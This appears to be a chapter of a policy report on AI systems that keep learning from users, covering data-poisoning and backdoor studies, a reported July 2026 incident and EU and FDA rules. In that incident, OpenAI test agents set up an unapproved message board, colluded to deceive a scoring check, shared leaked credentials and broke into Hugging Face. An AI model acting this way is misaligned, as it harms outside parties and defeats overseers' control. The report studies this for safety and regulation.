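The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' text. The team found the same pattern when they trained a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

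In averaging, 999 copies can outweigh one, but clean text probably doesn't offset this effect in the same way because it almost never contains the trigger. Training on it therefore does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears. Clean text would do more to offset a false claim about a well-known subject, because many examples would contradict the claim.

Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that making a model produce gibberish is a simple goal and that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

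The share of bad examples does matter for a different kind of attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained other models on the rest. Those models still tended to name the target as their favourite. A set with 2,000 bad examples and 3,000 clean ones worked as well as one with 4,000 bad and 6,000 clean, so the effect followed the proportion of bad examples, which was 40 percent in both sets. A few malicious users could not supply nearly that large a share of a popular chatbot's training examples, but a company that buys a ready-made set might get all of its examples from one source.

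The two findings are compatible because clean data does not affect a backdoor's distinctive trigger, while everything else the model learns about its preferences can weaken a general fondness for Britain. Backdoors and general biases are both risks for a service that trains on ratings.

### What defenders can do

Developers can counter data poisoning at three stages, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and safeguards. They can remove suspicious examples before training, reduce the influence of unreliable examples during training, or look for signs of poisoning in the finished model and try to remove its effects with further training.

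Filtering the data first is cheapest, because it catches an attack before the company has paid for the training. But Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences of this kind, and none reliably stopped their attack. The preference usually survived even when they gave one filter an exact description of the attack and its target, or had another model rewrite every answer in different words, apparently because it was spread thinly over thousands of harmless-looking answers. Tests of the finished model sometimes detected a problem, but they were less effective when the preference appeared only after a password.

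A company could also limit how much any one account's ratings count. This would make Hillel's attack more work, but if a few hundred examples are enough, someone with a few hundred accounts could still supply them. The limit would do nothing about the users in Williams's experiments, who each gave an honest opinion.

### How to take back a lesson

The three companies faced different versions of the same problem:

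| | Tay | GPT-4o update | Cursor's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal measured | What people said to it | Whether people liked an answer | Whether programmers kept the work or complained |
| Who could corrupt it | Anyone on Twitter | Anyone who rated answers, including honest users | Any user, and the model itself through gaps in the scoring |
| How soon others met a change | Within hours | At the next update | After about 2 hours for Tab and 5 for Composer |
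| How the company corrected it | Took Tay offline within about a day | Restored the old version in about five days | Changed the reward and kept training |

Cursor had the best signal, because whether users keep a piece of code is better evidence of its value than whether they like an answer. Tay had the worst, since it apparently didn't distinguish what people said from what it ought to repeat. Even with a better signal, someone still has to watch the system. Cursor discovered Composer's habit of asking questions through monitoring, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in the company's measurements.

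A fast loop helps with errors that show up quickly. If a new version of Composer starts breaking code, Cursor can replace it the same day. Errors that take longer to appear are much harder to undo. Suppose someone discovers that a model has been recommending an insecure function for the past 30 days. At one version every five hours, the company has released 144 versions in that time. It could go back to the version from a month ago, but it would lose everything useful the model had learned since. It could keep the current version and train against the one fault it knows about, but whatever caused that fault may have caused others. Or it could return to the old version and repeat the month's training without the bad examples, but only if it had kept all the data and knew which examples were bad.

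OpenAI had an easier choice because it released updates months apart and could trace the problem to a particular one. A company that updates its model every few hours needs to keep old versions, and a record of what went into each, before it has any reason to suspect a problem.

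## When many agents act together: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models changed one another's behaviour with no user involved. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of these agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

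The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

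### From a request for help to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, but without its usual safeguards.

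| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving notes for each other in a software service they share |
| 26 June to 6 July | Agents in an earlier run of the test take control of that service. It breaks down, and OpenAI replaces it, which erases the notes |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the test |
| 8 July | An agent asks for help with an impossible task, and others find the message |
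| 9 July | Agents divide up the work of deceiving the test's scoring system |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds drop other work to join |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stop running at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
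| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own test |

Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded events and found no tampering with its public models and datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, according to a later statement quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but the agents still downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems.

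OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the messages' significance at the time.

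### How the agents organised

The main message board began with an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a short request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The next morning another agent arrived with the same task. It had a much larger budget and could run for longer, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The newcomer became the board's main organiser. While active, it sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

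Since nearly all the agents ran on one model, these roles probably depended more on budget, timing and task than on ability. The agents also developed their own rules. They marked a message HOLD to ask others not to touch something, and VETO to block a plan. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. Nobody wrote to the first, but the second spread as other agents copied it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures.

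The rules worked unevenly. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But a different agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Other agents overwrote each other's work.

Some of the research depended on agents risking their own tasks. Organisers recruited agents that had little budget left and asked them to try things that might crash them. One volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back, and within ten minutes other agents had posted warnings on the board not to repeat it. An agent working alone could not have learned from such a crash.

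The board was a shared store that nobody had approved. OpenAI had deleted the earlier board on 6 July, but the agents had a new one within about two days. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for improvising ways to communicate, so deleting the messages did not remove that tendency from the model's weights.

### What they wanted from Hugging Face

According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat within four hours by working out the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fake a legitimate solution. Many hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scoring worked.

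The agents attacked a real company largely to get past that check, but OpenAI had never installed it. They could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scoring system, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as mentioning help for other agents. The scoring system was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely.

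OpenAI gives a different motive, saying the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The accounts overlap, because a record of an earlier run could contain both an answer and clues about the scoring. But the difference matters for safety, because an agent that is only looking for an answer has a reason to stop once it has one. These agents already had their flags and kept going.

In the transcripts, agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", while at least one called the attack malicious and refused to take part. This contradicts Fortune's suggestion in July that the models might not have considered the work cheating. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

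Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, but more skilful forgeries might have gone unnoticed. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and had the right to remove confidential details, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

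### The same mistake, hundreds of times

Seven hundred people might also have misunderstood the scoring, but someone would probably have submitted the flag to see what happened. One agent decided that its flag was likely to pass. But submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent that learned how the scoring worked this way could not tell the others. Some agents left scripts to report on the scoring after their runs ended, but the most Wijk and colleagues could confirm was the beginning of one command.

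Identical weights may have made the mistake harder to catch. The agents often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, which Wijk and colleagues think may be because they were instances of the same or similar models. This makes cooperation easy, but an agent is poorly placed to check the work of another that thinks exactly as it does. The agents had also read the same paper and repeated its supposed rule to newcomers, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the error came from the weights and how much from the conversation.

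Identical weights did not make the agents behave identically. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 percent of them used the board. Whether they used it depended heavily on the task. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to use the board.

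### A one-in-a-million act, a million times

Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something seriously harmful each time it runs. If a company runs it a million times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act is about 63 percent, the same as for a thousand copies of the uploaded engineer with a one-in-a-thousand chance each. On average there will be one such act. Now suppose the agent is harmful only when it gets a particular kind of broken task, and then half the time. The company starts its runs in batches of 1,000 with the same task, and one batch in 500,000 has the broken kind. The chance per run is still one in a million, and the average is still one harmful act per million runs, but the risk looks very different:

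| What the runs share | Chance of any harmful act | Harmful acts if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | Usually one or two |
| The same task within each batch of 1,000 | 0.2% | About 500 |
| One flaw that affects every run or none | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

A shared flaw makes incidents rarer but much larger. A company that has had no incidents may therefore be safe, or its agents may share a flaw that nothing has triggered yet.

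Influence between runs changes the result in another way. Suppose each agent that does something harmful draws in r others on average, and each of those draws in r more. The average number involved is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r),

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, each first offender leads to a group of two on average, and if r is 0.9, to a group of ten. If r is above 1, the behaviour can keep spreading until there is nobody left to recruit. The chance that some agent starts is still 63 percent, because the influence begins only after the first act.

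On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one of them confirmed a way in. Those agents had already joined a group devoted mostly to cheating, so the same message would probably have persuaded fewer agents elsewhere. But the rise took only hours, so a developer who waited for a second incident before acting would have been far too late.

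### Moltbook, where people were part of the crowd

In January 2026, agents had already appeared to form a society on Moltbook, a social network that people could read but where only agents were supposed to post. Posts in which agents seemed to found religions or plot against people attracted worldwide attention. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) studied a dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the network's first twelve days.

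Much of this turned out to involve people. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that a person could easily post as an agent. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, published the same month, used timing to distinguish posts prompted by people from those agents made on their own. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent posts at regular intervals unless a person keeps prompting it. Li examined six of the site's viral stories and could not trace any to a clearly autonomous agent. Three led back to accounts with irregular timing. Four accounts had produced about a third of all the comments.

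Some of the activity seems to have come from machines. Lewis argues that timing and other traces rule out a person writing for three of the agents. They adapted human ideas to practical problems. For example, Islamic scholars judge a saying of the Prophet partly by the chain of people who passed it on, and agents proposed similar chains for deciding which downloaded skills to trust. But timing can't show how much of Moltbook was human, because a person can write an agent's instructions once and let it post on schedule.

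The evidence from OpenAI is much better because Wijk and colleagues could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and read the reasoning behind it, and no person was prompting the agents as they worked. Moltbook's agents had little to gain from one another, whereas OpenAI's agents were all trying to pass the same test, so a trick one agent discovered could help hundreds.

### Theories of risk in groups

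Researchers had warned about such groups before either case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, argues that making each agent safe doesn't make a group of them safe. It describes three ways groups can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, their goals differ and they harm each other. In collusion, they cooperate when people don't want them to. The report also lists seven conditions that make failure more likely, including network effects and "emergent agency", in which a group has goals or abilities that its members lack.

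The July incident was mainly collusion, with a good deal of miscoordination when agents overwrote each other's files. It is harder to say whether the group showed emergent agency. It could do some things that single agents couldn't, but its goal of passing the test was one each member already had.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further, arguing that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of many lesser agents with complementary skills. One might gather data, another analyse it and a third write the software, so that the group could do what none could do alone. Nobody would have built a single system with all these abilities, so tests of individual models would miss the AGI.

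They proposed keeping such agents in controlled markets, cut off from the wider economy or connected to it only at guarded points. Agents would have verifiable identities and reputations, and their transactions would leave records for auditors. Automatic "circuit breakers" would halt activity that spread too fast, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

The incident gives the patchwork idea some support. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. However, they never saw the group achieve its main aim, a general way past the scoring system, and they couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nearly all the agents also had the same skills, whereas a patchwork depends on agents with different skills.

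A circuit breaker might have worked well, since anyone watching the board could easily have noticed it going from one message to over a thousand in three hours. Verified identities could have helped or hurt. The agents invented their own signatures so they could trust orders from their coordinators, and an official system could have served the same purpose.

### Can testing one instance certify a thousand?

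Identical weights do make testing easier in one respect, because a developer can learn something about every instance by testing one, whereas a thousand new employees would need a thousand interviews. Rare behaviour still takes many runs to rule out. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of a harmful act in any one run is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million independent test runs with no harmful acts.

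Even then, the result would apply only to agents working alone. Few of OpenAI's agents would have attacked Hugging Face by themselves, because most joined after reading what others had found. The test runs would also have to cover different situations, because a thousand runs on the same solvable task are almost no evidence of what happens when a task is impossible.

Testing agents in small groups may miss the problem, because the group may not include an agent that would start it. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A trial of 100 agents has about a 1 percent chance of including one, while a release of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. An easier test would be to show a single agent a planted board, with messages from others that are already cheating, and see whether it joins in, ignores them or reports them. In the incident, over 90 percent of the agents that had been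 on the board for several hours joined the attack, so a few dozen runs of this test would probably have found the problem.

A test that finds no problems in one instance can therefore show that a thousand instances are safe only if they can't affect each other. In July 2026, OpenAI believed that its agents couldn't affect each other.

### A badly designed test?

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. There is a good case for blaming the test, in which agents were told to hack, some had tasks that nobody could complete, and they worked for days without safeguards that customers' agents normally have. In a new evaluation, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems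 outside their task.

A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but enough additional runs can offset it. If the chance of an incident fell from one in 1,000 runs to one in 100,000, a million runs would still produce ten incidents on average.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in a Planned Obsolescence post giving her personal view. A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating or hiding information helped. That may well be right, but it isn't reassuring, because it would mean something similar could happen again without any unusual motive.

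The test explains why the trouble started better than it explains how far it spread. An agent working alone on an impossible task would most likely have used up its budget and failed. Over the network, hundreds of other agents could use what one agent discovered. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of OpenAI's software service.

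The behaviour also began before ExploitGym was involved. In May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using links it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Four days later, another agent couldn't reach a file about proteins and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks in these cases either, and customers will often set them by accident.

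## Rules for systems that keep learning from their users

The agents in OpenAI's test had fixed weights, so what the company learned about the model stayed true. Regulators have the same advantage with most products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). An assistant that trains on its users' reactions may behave differently a week after approval.

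Suppose a company sells an assistant for people with asthma. Its 100,000 users describe their symptoms, and it tells them whether to stay at home or see a doctor. They then rate its advice. Every Sunday the company trains the model on that week's ratings and gives everyone the new version. A year after the regulator examined the model, the company has changed it 52 times.

### When bad advice hides its own results

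The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The asthma assistant would be high-risk if medical-device law required an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment.

Under Article 15 of the Act, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs affect what it learns from later. They must also deal with any of these feedback loops that remain.

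The assistant could easily create such a loop. Suppose 1,000 patients have a dangerous attack in one week. The assistant sends 900 of them to a doctor and tells the other 100 to stay at home. The company hears about all 900 from their doctors, but only 20 of the other 100 report what happened. The company's records therefore show that the assistant caught 900 of 920 attacks, or 98 percent, when the true figure is 90 percent.

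Patients like reassurance, so training on ratings makes the assistant more reassuring. Suppose it now catches only 800 of 1,000 attacks, and again a fifth of the patients whose attacks it missed report back. The company's records then contain 840 attacks, of which the assistant caught 800, or 95 percent. Its true detection rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, but the company sees a fall of less than 3.

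The company could break the loop by phoning a random sample of the patients it told to stay at home, whatever rating they gave. Article 15 leaves the method to the developer. It also requires protection against people who tamper with training data, and submitting dishonest ratings would count as tampering.

### When an update makes a new product

Before selling a high-risk system, a company must check that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires another assessment after any "substantial modification". CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A change is substantial if the developer didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or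 alters the system's intended purpose.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes don't count as substantial if the developer decided on them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes.

Nobody can know in advance what the assistant's weights will be in week 30. The company can fix only the procedure and its limits, such as which ratings it will use, which tests each version must pass and how many dangerous attacks it may miss. The rules would then probably apply like this:

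| Change to the assistant | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Weekly training that stays within the limits | No |
| Weekly training that makes it miss more attacks than the plan allows | Probably |
| It starts advising people with heart disease | Yes, because its purpose has changed |
| A supplier replaces the language model underneath | Depends on whether the plan covered this |

If patients don't report missed attacks, the company can't tell that it has broken the limit in the second row.

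*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a developer must describe future changes, and that medical-device law has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification". The law firm Hogan Lovells finds it unclear how the two sets of rules apply together to devices that keep learning. The Commission is preparing guidelines, and CERRE suggests that they should list which changes count as substantial modifications and which don't.

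Until then, a company has an incentive to write the broadest plan its assessors will accept, because a broad plan lets it avoid repeated assessments. But assessors who accept such a plan are approving versions of the system that nobody has seen.

Even a narrow plan can miss an important effect. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set how readily an alarm sounds on the ward afterwards. The first system's maker retrains it on newer patients, following the approved plan exactly, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the same score now means something slightly different, so the alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Both companies have followed the rules, but they may not have tested the two systems together since the update.

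### Later dates and a grace period

Most of these duties don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment and education. They will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

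Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. An asthma assistant that went on sale in July 2028 could therefore start outside the high-risk rules. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether 52 weekly rounds of training amount to a significant change in design. If they don't, a product could learn every week and still avoid the rules on continued learning, which would defeat much of the purpose of those rules. The Commission should therefore settle the question before 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

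Medical devices may also face lighter duties under the AI Act. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that the corresponding AI Act duties can be limited. A separate Commission proposal would move medical devices to the part of the Act where few of its articles apply directly, as the Omnibus has already done for machinery. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, opposed the proposal in March and wanted to keep the current rules.

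### Planning for change in the United States

The FDA has a more developed procedure. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again. In a webinar on its *Final Guidance* (2025), the FDA described three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
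2. The modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and release each change.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that a plan should specify how often updates will happen, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether every device gets the same one. The asthma company would have to state in its plan that it updates all patients' assistants weekly. The updates would also have to stay within the approved use, so the company couldn't use the plan to extend the assistant from asthma to heart disease.

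Each Sunday the company would check that the plan lists the change and that the new version has passed the tests by the agreed methods. If both are true, it can release the version and file the evidence. If not, it will usually need to apply to the FDA. It will generally also need to apply to alter the plan.

The National Law Review notes that the guidance covers both automatic changes, or "continuous learning", and changes that a person has to approve. The FDA could therefore in principle authorise an assistant that retrains itself, but there appears to be no public record of it authorising one that learns from patients' reactions. The agency has authorised about 1,450 devices with AI, but apparently none that uses generative AI, which writes its own answers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

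Even ordinary change plans are rare. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for just 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. About a quarter of those plans reported no arrangement for notifying users of changes.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. The model is locked, meaning it doesn't learn in use. The makers retrained it separately, tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training, and required it to meet the original targets for overall accuracy. They also checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

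That is a careful way to make one update, but with weekly updates, comparing each version with the one before could allow a slow decline. If each version is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last for patients over 70, for example, the assistant could lose 26 points in a year without failing a test. Each group's results therefore need to be compared with those from the version the regulator approved.

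### Who agreed to teach it

The asthma company also needs permission to use what patients tell it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health information special protection, and a company will usually need explicit consent to train a commercial product on it. Patients must be able to refuse and still use the assistant. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, though withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful.

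General chatbots mostly work the other way round. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford studied the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. The settings that three of them described in late 2025 were:

| Personal accounts | Training on chats | What else the setting affects |
|---|---|---|
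| ChatGPT | On unless the user turns it off | Chats stay in the user's history either way |
| Claude | The user chooses, but the switch starts at "on" | Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if it is on, and usually 30 days if it is off |
| Gemini | On by default for adults | Google may keep chats that people have reviewed for up to three years |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' chats by default. OpenAI has also promised not to train its main models on conversations in ChatGPT Health, a separate section of ChatGPT that it introduced in January 2026.

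OpenAI has warned on its help pages that if a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has turned off training. A patient might think she is rating only one answer and not realise that she is also allowing OpenAI to train on her description of her symptoms.

A setting that is on by default doesn't count as consent under European law. Developers generally rely instead on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their own needs against users' rights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepted that this ground could sometimes justify training a model, but it isn't enough by itself for health data.

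Asking patients properly for permission would probably leave the assistant with fewer conversations to learn from. If 40,000 of the 100,000 patients agree, the assistant will learn only from them, and they may be younger or healthier than the rest. The company could keep conversations on patients' phones and collect only the changes to the model's weights, as some keyboard apps do, but it would still need permission, and each patient would still influence the shared model.

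### Taking a patient's data back

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, with some exceptions. If a patient leaves and asks for this, the company can delete her conversations from its database, but it may already have used them to train 30 versions of the assistant.

European authorities disagree on whether a model's weights contain a user's personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board said this isn't always true and that authorities must judge each model separately. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. An authority could order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete the training data or even the model.

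France's data protection authority, CNIL, gave more practical advice in 2025. A developer may have to retrain a model that contains personal data, and can deal with several requests at once. If retraining would be disproportionate, filters that keep the data out of the model's answers may be acceptable.

How much private information someone could extract from the assistant depends largely on what the company trains it on. A model trained to reproduce patients' messages may memorise an unusual one, including a name or a rare combination of illnesses. Training on a thumbs-up, which makes one kind of answer slightly more likely, leaves much less to extract.

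American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which made a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures after misleading them about how it used the technology. Such orders strongly deter companies from misusing data, but destroying a model would be a poor response to one patient's request, because 99,999 other patients would lose the assistant.

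### What machine unlearning removes

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The only sure method is to retrain the model without that data. The asthma company could do this every week by going back to the version the regulator approved and training it on all the ratings the company still has permission to use. If a patient asked for erasure on Tuesday, their ratings would not influence Sunday's version.

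This costs more than building on last week's model. In week 52, the company would train on 52 weeks of ratings instead of one. Over the year, it would process more than 26 times as much data. That may be affordable for a small model.

In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. The developer divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To erase one person's data, it retrains only the model for that person's group. With 20 groups of 5,000 patients, a single request takes a twentieth of the work. But if 100 patients ask in the same week, the chance that a given group contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything.

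Other methods adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted material. They are much cheaper, but tests suggest that they often hide information instead of removing it:

- Weijia Shi and colleagues tried eight methods in 2024 on models with 7 billion weights. Most reduced the models' ability to repeat the deleted text, but with all except one, an outsider could still learn a good deal about whether the text had been in the training data. The methods also coped badly with a series of requests, which is what a weekly service would receive.
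- Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 percent of their earlier accuracy on the others, so most of the knowledge was still there.
- Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models kept 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, on average, when the method also tried to preserve their other abilities. After the team rounded the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 percent.

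Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning may change each weight only slightly. If unlearning moves a weight from 2.41 to 2.44 and the developer then rounds it to one decimal place, the result is 2.4, the same as if the weight had never changed.

Keeping data out works better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological weapons before training, and the resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the subject. Another option is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can affect the weights much. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-weight model, and found no detectable memorisation, but the model was only about as capable as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Google's guarantee also covered single passages of text, so it would be weaker for an asthma patient who writes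 to the assistant every week.

Erasure also conflicts with keeping old versions for a rollback like GPT-4o's, because those versions retain the influence of patients who have since left. One compromise would be to keep a few old versions locked away for emergencies, delete them on a fixed schedule and tell patients this before they consent.

### Should a weekly update wait for review?

The FDA aims to decide on most applications for moderate-risk devices within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. The asthma company's weekly schedule calls for about 13 more versions in that time, so reviewing each one separately would effectively end weekly learning.

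Supporters of faster updates argue that delay harms patients too. If the assistant misreads the side effects of a new inhaler and this harms five people a week, a 13-week review would allow 65 injuries that the company knew how to prevent. Eglovitch reports that Dabek and colleagues called the low use of change plans a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Doctors also learn from their patients without applying for a new licence each week, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some people want to regulate generative AI more like a health professional than a device. But a doctor who learns a bad lesson passes it on mainly to her own patients, while the assistant would pass it on to 100,000 people in its Sunday update.

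The costs can be compared roughly. Suppose a bad update harms 50 people a week and the company takes four weeks to notice, so that it harms 200 in all. If a review would catch every bad update, it prevents more harm than it causes when

200 × (chance that the update is bad) > 13 × (weekly harm the update would prevent).

For the inhaler correction, the right-hand side is 65, so review is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad update is above 32.5 percent. A routine update might prevent one injury every ten weeks, which makes the right-hand side 1.3 and review worthwhile if the chance is above 0.65 percent. Someone can therefore reasonably want urgent corrections to go out at once and routine updates to wait for review.

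An approved change plan is meant to avoid this choice by having the procedure reviewed once. That works only if the company's tests can distinguish a good version from a bad one, and a week is too short for that. The company would need to know what happened in about 70 dangerous attacks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent in the share caught. If it first tried each version on 1,000 patients, it would see about ten attacks a week, so the trial would take seven weeks. Detecting a fall to 88 percent would take about 1,500 attacks, more than all 100,000 patients have in a week.

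Regulators could therefore tie the pace of routine updates to how quickly a company learns what happened to its patients. For this assistant, that might mean an update every few months, with weekly monitoring in between. Some people want the FDA to have new powers over monitoring after release, while others think its existing powers are enough. Congress has asked the agency what legal changes it needs.

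A company should be able to go back to an earlier version without waiting. In most cases, FDA guidance from 2017 lets companies restore a device to its last cleared specification without a new application. For the assistant, that would mean reinstalling weights that the regulator has already examined, provided the company has kept them.

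## Identifying and stopping agents in rented data centres

A company can restore an older version of a model only on machines it can access. An agent may run on computers owned by several cloud providers in different countries, and perhaps nobody knows about all of these computers.

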